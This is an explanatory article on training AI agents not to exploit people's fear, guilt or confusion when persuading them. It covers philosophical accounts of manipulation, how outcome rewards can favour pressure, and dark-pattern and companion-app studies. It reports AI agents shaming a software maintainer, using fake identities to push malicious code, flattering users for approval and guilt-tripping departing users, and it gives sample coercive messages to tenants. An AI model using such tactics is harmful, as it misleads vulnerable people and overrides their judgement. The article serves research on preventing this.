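# Training AI models not to exploit people's distress when they try to persuade

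## What does it mean for an AI agent to exploit someone's distress?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps, such as sending a message, reading the reply and writing the next one. Some goals depend on another person's decision. An agent might have to persuade someone to donate to a charity, accept treatment at a clinic, repay a loan or keep using an app. Frightening, shaming or confusing the person can look like the quickest way to do this. AI safety researchers study how often language models apply such pressure, why training can encourage it and how developers might train models to persuade without it.

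Suppose a tenant owes $2,400 in rent. Her landlord's agent has to get her to accept a repayment plan of $200 a month, on top of the rent, for a year. If she hasn't signed by 30 June, the landlord will file for eviction on 1 July. Filing opens a court case, and she can contest the claim at a hearing some weeks later. She has two children and about $150 left each month after rent and food.

The agent could send a plain message: "You owe $2,400. Without a signed plan by 30 June, the landlord will file for eviction on 1 July. A court would then set a hearing, and you could contest the claim there. The plan costs $200 a month for a year." This may well frighten her, but her fear would be proportionate to her situation, and the message gives her what she needs to decide: the sum, the date, and what happens if she refuses or agrees. She can compare $200 with $150, see that the plan will fail in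 its first month, and ask for a longer one.

Or it could send a frightening message: "Sign tonight or you could be on the street by the weekend. No landlord will ever rent to you again." She would then be basing her decision on a false picture of her situation. The false deadline is especially harmful because she loses the weeks in which she might have done the sum or talked to a housing adviser.

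A blaming message works differently: "Your children may lose their home because of choices you made. A parent who cared about them would have signed by now." This message makes no false claim about the debt and says nothing about the plan. It makes refusing, or even asking for a week to think, look like proof that she is a bad parent. The effect on her children is relevant to the decision, and an agent could fairly mention that an eviction might mean a new school. But the judgment of her character is irrelevant, because it would apply equally well whether the plan cost $20 a month or $2,000.

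AI agents already deal with people who are behind on payments. GlobeSt (2023), a property trade publication, described an automated system that answered tenants' questions about overdue rent and offered them a payment plan. The company's staff had previously knocked on doors. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans and found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Those calls predate the current generation of models, so the gap may have narrowed.

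### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

*Distress* here covers fear, anxiety, guilt, shame and confusion in the person the agent addresses. *Persuasion* is any attempt to use communication to change what someone believes or does, though some writers limit the word to argument and others extend it to force. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, fall between the two and include both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Rational persuasion* offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and, in the same session, shame the client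 about their body.

*Deception*, or causing false beliefs on purpose, is one kind of manipulation. The frightening message is deceptive, but the blaming message need not be, since the tenant may really have made poor choices. El-Sayed and colleagues note that taking advantage of someone's emotions does not necessarily give them a false belief. A check for false statements would therefore miss the blaming message.

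*Coercion* narrows a person's options, typically by a threat. "Sign, or I will tell your employer about the debt" is coercive. The landlord's plan to go to court is a borderline case, because it is also a kind of threat, but a lawful one that the tenant needs to know about. Researchers sometimes use the word more loosely. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone is unique*, tested 16 language models as debt collectors and found that the messages often came across as "subtly coercive", for example when a model stressed legal consequences without acknowledging the debtor's distress. Under the stricter definition, such a message is pressure rather than coercion, because it leaves the debtor's options unchanged.

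*Affective exploitation* is raising or using a person's distress to win agreement that the relevant facts and reasons do not support. The plain message raises distress but is not exploitative, because if the tenant signs in response to it, she does so on the facts. The frightening and blaming messages are exploitative because they use distress to get her to sign even though she cannot afford the payments.

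If she had $400 to spare each month, the case would be harder. The plan might then be her best option, and signing out of fear would leave her better off. Even so, the facts would give her a reason to sign by 30 June, but not to sign tonight. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm, and such a case could involve the first without the second. Process harm is the failure to respect the person's ability to think the matter through, and it occurs whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action in a way that harms them. The researchers therefore measure both a model's *propensity*, or how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its *efficacy*, or how much its messages change what people believe and do.

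### Distress that was there already

The plain message causes distress without exploiting it. An agent can also exploit distress it did not cause. Suppose the tenant writes that she has not slept for a week and feels she has failed her children, and the agent replies, "You can make this feeling stop tonight, just sign." The reply adds no new fear or guilt, but it exploits the distress she already feels by offering her relief if she signs.

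*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists unethical tactics for testing models, including some that cause distress and some that exploit distress a person already feels. A *tactic* is a recognisable move in a message, which other papers call a "cue" or "strategy". Fear-mongering means exaggerating a threat to scare someone into compliance, and guilt-tripping means making someone feel guilty for refusing, even when refusing serves their interests or values. A separate entry covers targeting people whose age, mental health or emotional distress already limits their capacity to decide.

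The debt-collection study suggests how much a collector could gain from distress that already exists. Yang and colleagues had a language model play 1,000 debtors of different temperaments, a quarter of them "helpless". Averaged over the models playing collector, helpless debtors reached an agreement in 80% of conversations, against 65% for debtors as a whole, but their plans scored lower on long-term sustainability, at 91% against 95%. Confrontational debtors agreed only 53% of the time, but the plans they accepted scored 97%. These results suggest that a collector can gain from distress without causing any, though they don't prove that the collectors played on anyone's helplessness, since a character written as helpless may simply give in sooner. The software that rated the conversations also scored helpless debtors' satisfaction above the average, so a good satisfaction score is weak evidence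 that a person got a fair deal.

An agent can exploit confusion in much the same way. Liu and colleagues include a tactic of "overwhelming information", which means using so much material, or such complex language, that the person gives in. The landlord's agent might send the tenant two pages on the apportionment of arrears, waiver clauses and the accrual of court costs, then add, "Or sign here and I'll take care of it." Every sentence could be true, but the tenant signs to escape the two pages, not because of the plan's terms. An agent can also make people doubt themselves, for example by asking the tenant whether she is quite sure she made that payment in March when the records show that she did. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues, including inducing doubt in a person's own perception, appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency.

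An honest explanation can also confuse people, for example when a repayment plan is complicated. If a message is confusing, it is fair to ask whether the agent withheld a simpler explanation that was also true.

### How a language model learns to persuade

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set them by training the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is a poor assistant. OpenAI says it then trains the models in ChatGPT on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or by existing models, and after that with *reinforcement learning*.

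In the stage that uses examples, the model learns to imitate good replies to tenants that somebody has written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts of its own, and each receives a score, called the *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the model's behaviour moves towards whatever earned reward, including behaviour that no one would have written as an example.

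The simplest reward for the landlord's agent would be 1 if the tenant signs and 0 if she does not. This is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the result. Suppose the plain message gets 50 signatures in every 100 conversations and the frightening one gets 60. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, so training favours the frightening message without taking into account why the tenants signed.

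Developers can hardly let a partly trained agent practise on thousands of real tenants, so they often use a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the person the agent talks to. To score the conversations, they often use a *judge model*, a language model instructed to label or grade another model's messages.

The debt-collection study used both. Yang and colleagues began with 1,000 real conversations from a financial technology company and built 11,000 artificial debtors, each with finances, a temperament, some degree of legal and financial understanding, and a life story. Their own agent, DebtGPT, drafts several replies at each turn. A judge model ranks the drafts for respect and empathy, transparency and feasibility. It does so twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judge models can favour a position in the list. The best drafts then go forward into simulated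 conversations, and each whole conversation τ receives a reward:

R(τ) = w₁ · R_agreement(τ) + w₂ · R_experience(τ)

The agreement term measures how favourable the repayment deal is to the creditor. The experience term is a judge model's rating of the conversation from the debtor's side, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. Training then moves the agent towards the reply that led to the better conversation and away from its rival. (The method, direct preference optimisation, is a close relative of reinforcement learning that learns from pairs of better and worse replies.)

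Researchers build tests from the same parts. Liu and colleagues gave their simulated users explicit weaknesses. For example, one user dreads letting others down, and another gets lost when faced with jargon. A judge model scored 15 tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). It was given the true facts of each case, which let it catch lies as well as pressure. Human checkers found its assessments accurate 92.6% of the time.

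That is a good figure for a judge. The simulated user is the weaker part, because a model told to be easily overwhelmed will act overwhelmed when a real tenant might hang up. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model they tested used manipulative cues more often in synthetic conversations than with real participants, probably because simulated people behave differently.

### Where the goal comes from

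In the tenant's case, the *operator*, the business that deploys the agent, supplied the goal. Operators usually do this in a system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt can give a goal with or without a method. Akbulut and colleagues tried both by giving a model a hidden aim and telling it either to use particular manipulative cues or not to deceive anyone. In the second case, any pressure on the person came from the model rather than its instructions.

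In other cases, nobody asks the agent to persuade anyone, but partway through a task it needs someone's consent. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who volunteers as a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, turned down a code change from an AI agent. The agent looked into his past work and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, but had not told it to attack anyone. Shambaugh thought there was a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction. The operator's setup may still have contributed, because the file that defined the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down." A more serious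 case occurred in a security test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve malicious code, though no one had told it to deceive.

A goal can also come from training. If the reward includes users' approval, the model may learn to seek approval in every conversation, whatever the operator wants. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an April 2025 post about an update that made the model too flattering and agreeable, describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and acknowledges that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". An agent built on a model like that might play down the tenant's court date because bad news earns poor ratings, and its system prompt would not show the reason.

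## When is it wrong to frighten someone or make them feel guilty in order to persuade them?

Philosophers usually treat this as a question about manipulation, and they disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantially revised March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could make her feel guilty, heighten her fear of some part of her plan, nag her, or threaten to sulk. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, depending on the details. For example, making Tonya feel guilty about her plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral.

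The remaining questions are what manipulation is and what makes it wrong when it is wrong. They are easy to confuse, and four cases help answer both.

- **The doctor.** A doctor tells a man with untreated diabetes that he could lose a foot, how likely that is and how far treatment would reduce the risk. All of it is accurate, and it terrifies him.
- **The photograph.** A charity asks for $30 beneath a picture of a starving child. The picture is genuine and the money will buy food.
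- **The guilt trip.** Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels. The philosopher Anne Barnhill devised this case, and Mike's guilt trip is open, since Janice can see exactly what he is doing.
- **The 2 a.m. message.** The landlord's agent sends the tenant the plain message about her $2,400 debt, word for word. But it has held the message back since the afternoon, and sends it when she writes at two in the morning that she is panicking and can't think.

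The doctor seems blameless, unlike the landlord's agent. Mike is doing something wrong, though many parents have done the same. The photograph is harder to judge, and a good definition should help explain why.

### Four definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which works without the person's awareness or by defeating assumptions that people can normally rely on. In their example, graphic warnings on cigarette packs are not manipulative, because smokers can easily guess why the warnings are there. But if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print them, hoping to drive smokers to drink, smokers could rightly feel manipulated. Exploiting a weakness is one means of hidden influence, and targeting an individual makes it more worrying, but influence can be manipulative without either as long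 as it is hidden.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, for instance, and emotions should be appropriate to the situation. Manipulation means trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting. The manipulator's own view matters because someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith has made a mistake but has not manipulated anyone.

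Barnhill's 2014 definition builds on the same ideals but also considers the person's interests. In her view, manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of those ideals, in ways that are typically not in their self-interest or are likely not to be in the present case.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it will reveal to that person any reasons she has for doing it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but he now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

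Applied to the four cases, the definitions give different answers to the question "Is this manipulation?"

| | Doctor | Photograph | Guilt trip | 2 a.m. message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | No | No | No | Yes, because she doesn't know the agent waited |
| Noggle: moving someone away from an ideal | No | No, if the charity thinks the pity is appropriate | No, because Mike thinks the guilt is appropriate | Yes, if the agent wants panic to crowd out other facts |
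| Barnhill: falling short, against self-interest | No | Only if the pity is excessive | Yes | Yes, because she can't afford the plan |
| Klenk: indifference to reasons | No, if the doctor chose the warning to show him his reasons | Yes, if the charity chose the picture only because it raises money | Yes | Yes |

### The open guilt trip

Susser and colleagues know about Barnhill's case and accept the verdict. They would argue that Janice is aware of what Mike is doing, so she can weigh it up like anything else. If she cannot resist, he has coerced her. If she can resist and doesn't, she has still made her own decision, though for a bad reason.

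This is not very convincing, though it keeps the definition simple. It is strange to call what Mike does coercion, since he takes away none of Janice's options. Saying that she acted on a bad reason only restates the complaint against him, because he gave her that reason knowing it would work.

Klenk also objects, more generally, that if manipulation has to stay hidden, anyone who sees through an attempt was never manipulated. The obvious policy would then be to teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining the people who try to manipulate them. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative *practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to succeed. A company that tries to conceal its influence is therefore at fault even if some users notice. But this answer doesn't cover Mike, because he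 conceals nothing.

Noggle's 1996 account clears Mike for a different reason: he sincerely believes Janice ought to feel guilty. Noggle accepted the much less comfortable implication that a racist who stirs up racial fear is not acting manipulatively if he thinks the fear is appropriate. In her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Barnhill discusses this implication using a 2018 American campaign advertisement that linked a caravan of Central American migrants to a man who had killed two police officers. On Noggle's account, one would have to know what the campaign team believed before calling the advertisement manipulative. Werner (2024) argues that an account centred on the influencer must consider whether the influencer's beliefs are valid.

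A defender could reply that Mike and the racist are still to blame, though for holding a view without good grounds. That reply is fair for people but less useful for a language model, because nobody can say with confidence what a model thinks a tenant ought to feel, or whether it has a view.

Noggle has since changed his account. In his 2025 version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, and one kind of mistake is giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. If Janice still thinks the trip is safe and worthwhile, cancelling it is a mistake in this sense. But she might cancel because she has decided that peace with her parents matters more to her than New York. Her mistake is then hard to identify, even though Mike has behaved no better.

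### The photograph and the 2 a.m. message

Klenk's definition works well for Mike's case but less well for the photograph. Suppose the charity tried twenty pictures and kept the one that raised the most money. The charity would have kept that picture whether or not it showed donors any reason to give, so the appeal is manipulative by Klenk's definition. So is a great deal of ordinary selling, as Klenk acknowledges. He replies that manipulation need not be wrong. Parents of small children, for instance, often use whatever works, because the children can't yet follow the reasons. His reply is consistent, but it means that people can't use the definition alone to decide which manipulation to avoid.

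Klenk's standard does closely describe one kind of AI training, in which an outcome reward selects messages the way the charity selected its picture. If the plain message had won more signatures, training would have favoured it whether or not it was honest. By that standard, the resulting agent would be manipulative even when it sent the plain message. This seems wrong as a verdict on the message but more reasonable as a verdict on the agent, which would abandon the plain message as soon as another one worked better.

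People disagree about whether a program can manipulate anyone without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out versions of an app and keeps whichever increases some target behaviour. One could deny that this is manipulation, call it manipulation in a looser sense, or hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. The choice makes little practical difference to someone training a model, because the tenant needs the same protection in each case.

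The 2 a.m. message is a difficult case for the other definitions. In a similar case, Susser and colleagues judge that Uber's notifications urging drivers to stay on the road are not manipulative, because drivers can see what the notifications are for, though they would worry if Uber secretly timed them to bills coming due. But suppose the landlord's agent is open about the timing and adds, "I waited until now because you are more likely to sign when you are upset." Nothing is hidden any more, yet a woman who has just said that she can't think may be unable to discount the message as a calm person could.

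Noggle's definition has the opposite problem. Read strictly, it covers only attempts to move someone *further* from the ideal than she already is, and the tenant was panicking before the message arrived. His best reply is that emotions make some facts stand out and push others into the background, and the agent may want her to focus on the court date so that she never works out whether she can afford the plan. That would move her further from the ideal, but it counts as manipulation only if the agent intends it. Barnhill's definition doesn't mention intention, but it does depend on the tenant's interests, so it becomes harder to apply if she can afford the plan and it suits her. Barnhill would then have to rely on the word "typically" in her definition and argue that deciding in a panic is usually bad for people, even though it did no harm this time.

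### When does an emotion fit the facts?

On three of the four accounts, the photograph is acceptable if pity is an appropriate response to it, or close to one, so the meaning of "appropriate" matters. Noggle gives three conditions. First, the belief behind the emotion should be true. For example, fear makes sense for someone who wants to keep her home and thinks she probably won't, provided she is right about the danger. Second, the emotion should be of the right kind. In Noggle's example, Mary has to cancel a picnic, which gives Peter a reason to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her instead. Third, the emotion should draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation.

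The tenant's fear of going to court meets all three conditions. The shame that the blaming message is meant to cause does not, because wanting time to read a repayment plan doesn't make her a bad mother.

Noggle admits that there is no procedure for deciding whether an emotion fits a situation. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for shame or only regret. Even when everyone agrees that an emotion fits, appealing to it can still be unfair.

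Timing can make it wrong to stir up even a reasonable fear. Noggle imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, who are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill's employer may be about to lay people off, and her anxiety about this is reasonable. Jack mentions it during the argument because an anxious Jill is easier to bully, though her fear has no bearing on the holidays. The 2 a.m. message is a subtler case because the fear does concern the decision, but the recipient can no longer do anything with the information except react to it, as she could have that afternoon.

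The intensity of an appeal also matters. A vivid appeal can be fair. Graphic films about texting while driving don't seem manipulative, even if viewers learn nothing new from them, because many drivers know about the danger without taking it seriously. How much fear it is right to arouse also depends on how afraid the person already is. A diabetic who has shrugged off warnings for ten years may need to hear an amputation described before he is as worried as he should be. The same description could be cruel to a patient who already lies awake thinking about losing a limb. Mike's case is similar. His worry is real, and Janice might reasonably feel a twinge of guilt about it, but he is trying to make her feel much guiltier than that.

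Persuasion can also be wrong when it exploits a known weakness, even if everything said is true and relevant. Suppose the tenant has mentioned that her mother once lost their home, and the agent then brings up her children in every message. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people on this basis. Susser and colleagues write that any company that did so would be manipulative beyond doubt. But knowing about a weakness isn't harmful in itself. A doctor who knows that a patient panics easily can slow down, give the odds first and offer a second appointment.

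### Pressure for the person's own good

Suppose a man keeps missing doses of his heart medicine. The agent that sends his reminders discovers that he takes the pills whenever it describes his daughter at his funeral. He stays healthier as a result, so what is wrong with the reminders?

Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would think that he was justified overall, but that an honest way of helping her would have been better. Philosophers call an act like this *pro tanto* wrong, which means there is a real moral reason against it, even if other reasons outweigh it. If this is right, a good result can excuse the funeral reminders only if honest ones had no chance of working.

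The usual explanation of what is wrong with them appeals to autonomy, or people's capacity to make their own choices. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. Sarah Buss objects that people who give in to manipulation still make a choice, and that a person who values autonomy might welcome quite a lot of manipulation, for example in courtship. Defenders can reply that autonomy also involves being able to pursue one's own aims, which pressure and false beliefs both make harder. The man does choose to take each pill, but he does it to get rid of an image that the agent put in his head, and he may never have weighed up the treatment.

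*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a different argument, which doesn't rely on autonomy. It argues that when someone is manipulated, an outsider makes the choice instead of the person whose life it affects, who is likely to know more. Perhaps the man skips his pills because they make him dizzy and he has fallen twice. The funeral reminders work so well that nobody asks him why he skips them. If the agent had asked, it could have learned about the falls and told him to call his doctor.

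This argument seems the more useful one for AI agents, because it holds even for someone who cares only about results. It is weakest in emergencies, when the stakes are clear and there is no time to ask questions. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping, though they would still weigh it as a harm against the benefits. Few persuasive agents work in such conditions. The landlord's agent can always ask the tenant what she can afford. The agent also works for someone who profits when she signs, so a rule that allowed pressure "when it benefits the person" would let the side with the most to gain from misjudging her interests decide what benefits her.

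El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) distinguish between process harm, which comes from how someone is persuaded, and outcome harm, which comes from the result. The heart patient suffers process harm because the agent bypasses his judgement, but perhaps no outcome harm. The tenant might read the plain message on a quiet afternoon, sign because she is counting on overtime that never comes, and default in August. She would suffer outcome harm even though the agent had treated her fairly. El-Sayed and colleagues observed that existing efforts to reduce harm prioritised outcomes over process. A developer who measured only outcomes would record the funeral reminders as a success, but examining only the process would miss the tenant's default.

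### What a trainer could turn into a label

To train a model not to pressure people unfairly, developers need labels that a person or a judge model can apply consistently. "Manipulative" is a poor label if philosophers can't agree on what it means. In her chapter for Jongepier and Klenk, Barnhill recommends instead identifying the specific feature that prompts the complaint, then asking whether influence of that kind is a problem.

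Advertising and public relations professionals have had a checklist of this sort since 2001, when Sherry Baker and David Martinson published the TARES test. Its five principles are truthfulness of the message, authenticity of the persuader, respect for the audience, equity (fairness) of the appeal, and social responsibility. Only truthfulness can readily be checked by comparing the message with the facts. Authenticity is partly about motives, and equity depends on how well the audience can understand and resist the appeal.

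The four cases suggest some narrower labels. A judge model that has the true facts of the situation could look for:

- a false or exaggerated claim, including a deadline that doesn't exist;
- a missing fact that the person needs, such as the court hearing that follows an eviction filing;
- a judgement of the person's character offered as a reason;
- a distressing fact that has no bearing on the decision, like Jill's job;
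- relief from a feeling offered as the reason to agree.

None of these would catch the 2 a.m. message. A judge would also need a record of what the agent knew and when, and of what the tenant had just written. It could then flag an agent that withheld news, or one that asked for a signature right after someone described panicking. Some flags would be mistaken, because an agent that writes to a frightened person at 2 a.m. may only be replying to her message.

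Klenk's test is whether the persuader would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. One could only guess the answer for Mike, but a trainer can rerun a model's conversation with different facts. If the plan costs $2,000 a month instead of $200, for example, the tenant has an overwhelming reason to refuse. An agent that still tells her to think of her children and sign is not choosing that appeal for the reasons it reveals. Establishing this takes many conversations, and the resulting label applies to the agent's general behaviour, not to any one message.

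Other criteria, such as proportion, are much harder to label. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the doctor needed to describe the amputation, and even if they knew the odds of losing a foot, they could still disagree about how frightened the patient ought to be. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence, which is a reason to prefer graded scores to a yes or no. But a score of 3 out of 5 for excessive fear would still depend on someone's opinion of how much fear was right.

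Guilt is even harder to judge, because what a person deserves to feel depends on her history and on who is speaking. A sister can say things about an unpaid debt that a collection agent can't. Whether the charity's photograph took advantage of a donor may depend on whether she is glad a week later that she gave the $30, which the transcript of the appeal won't show.

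## What has research on dark patterns found about emotional pressure?

Websites used emotional pressure on customers long before language models did. Some online shops show a pop-up that offers a discount in exchange for an email address, with a refusal button that reads "No thanks, I like paying full price". The shop applies this pressure openly, as Mike did with his guilt trip. The customer is free to refuse, but only by clicking a button that mildly insults her.

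Designers call this *confirmshaming*. It is one of many *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer users into choices they did not intend, usually to the provider's benefit. Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, introduced the term "dark patterns" in a blog post. Most bad design comes from laziness or mistakes, but Brignull (2010) explained in *Dark Patterns* that dark patterns are the work of people who understand psychology well and have taken great care.

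Researchers who study dark patterns count how often a design appears and test how many people fall for it. More recently, they have begun to do the same for chatbots. They have mostly not addressed how customers deserve to feel.

### Shopping sites

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used a program to visit about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 popular shopping sites. The program added items to the basket, went to the checkout and recorded the text along the way. The researchers then used software to group similar text and read through the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of those checked, and the more popular sites were more likely to have them. The true figure was probably higher, because the method largely missed tricks that rely on colour or layout.

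Confirmshaming accounted for 169 of the 1,818 cases. Shops used time pressure and scarcity much more often, with 632 low-stock warnings and 393 countdown timers. The program checked the timers every four hours for five days. Of these, 157 were deceptive because they either restarted with the same offer or ran out without the offer ending. These are milder versions of the landlord's false deadline. Nine more cases used confusing wording, such as a box that customers had to untick to avoid receiving emails.

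The researchers also rated each type of dark pattern on five characteristics, including whether it is covert and whether it deceives. They classed confirmshaming as neither covert nor deceptive, but as asymmetric, meaning that it puts a burden on one choice and not on the other. The blaming message to the tenant is asymmetric in the same way, since it makes refusing shameful but not signing. Asymmetry is useful for labelling messages because a reader can compare what a message attaches to "yes" and to "no" without first deciding how guilty the person ought to feel. But asymmetry alone isn't enough to identify emotional pressure, because the plain message is also asymmetric when it accurately tells the tenant that only refusal leads to court.

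In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested whether dark patterns work. They told a large sample of American consumers that they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and varied what people had to do to decline it. With a simple choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% kept the plan. A mild set of dark patterns, which included a refusal option worded to say that people did not want to protect their data, raised this to 25.8%. An aggressive set, with more screens to get through, raised it to 41.9%. The aggressive set also made people angry, but the mild set mostly did not.

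Those figures are for combinations of tricks, so they don't show how much the shaming contributed. A second experiment tested designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles worked best, loaded wording worked moderately well, and messages telling people to act now had no detectable effect. That last result is odd because low-stock warnings and countdown timers made up more than half of all the dark patterns in the survey. Perhaps such messages work better for shoes than for an insurance-like service, or perhaps shops copy each other without checking whether the messages work.

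### Saying goodbye to a companion app

In a companion app, a language model plays a friend, a partner or a confidant. Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. Users say goodbye to these apps, which visitors to a shopping site don't do.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first searched conversation records from three chatbots for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg" (got to go). They found these in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old and widely used chatbot, and in about 12% of those with the other two. In long conversations, the share could exceed half. When users say goodbye instead of just closing the browser tab, the app can send a message urging them to stay.

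To find out how apps use that chance, the researchers tested six of them with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers read each reply and decided whether it was emotionally manipulative.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps that used such tactics. Across all six apps, 374 of the 1,200 farewells, or about 31%, got a manipulative reply.

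Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time of the study it carried no advertisements and sold no extras. The researchers had predicted that it would behave differently from the other apps. They found no emotional pressure in its responses, which shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay. This result is consistent with the idea that the business model matters, but one app can't establish that. Chai did carry advertisements, yet its rate of emotional pressure was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's.

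Two features of the audit make its rates harder to interpret. First, the paper's abstract speaks of "real farewells", but the apps were real and the users were not. A person with months of history on Replika might not get the same reply as a stranger who has sent four messages. Second, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many characters, often created by users, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A character written to be jealous may well object when the user leaves, so some of the pressure may come from the people who wrote the characters. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from training. Training on user approval could produce it without anyone at the company having asked for it.

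### What the pleading did

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, and others said leaving would hurt the companion. Some demanded an answer to a question, hinted at something worth staying for, or described holding the user back by force. A few continued the conversation as if the user had not said goodbye.

An experiment in May 2025 tested the first five tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of the manipulative replies. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of the same replies, attributed to a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop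 using it. The table shows the results alongside those of the audit.

| Jessie's reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after goodbye (average) | Seconds spent after goodbye (average) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
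| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | – | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100%, evidently because some replies combined tactics. For the last column, the ordinary goodbye was a cooler "Okay. That's all for now".)

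Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of "up to 14×", from a baseline of about one message for every four people. The most effective reply therefore gained only three to four messages and less than a minute and a half per person. A company with millions of users would still notice a gain of that size.

The same reply also gave people a reason to write back, which the ordinary goodbye didn't. Jessie announced one more thing to say and then didn't say it, so anyone who wanted to hear it had to respond. A better comparison would have included a reply that asked a friendly question without any pressure. Without one, we can't tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from Jessie leaving the conversation open.

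It also matters that the participants hadn't chosen to leave. The researchers had paid them for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. Somebody who has to catch a bus would presumably be harder to keep in the conversation, and somebody lonely might be easier.

### Anger and curiosity

After the chat, participants rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. The researchers then ran a *mediation analysis*, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case a feeling. If Jessie's pleading made people feel guilty, and those who felt guiltier then wrote more, guilt would count as a mediator.

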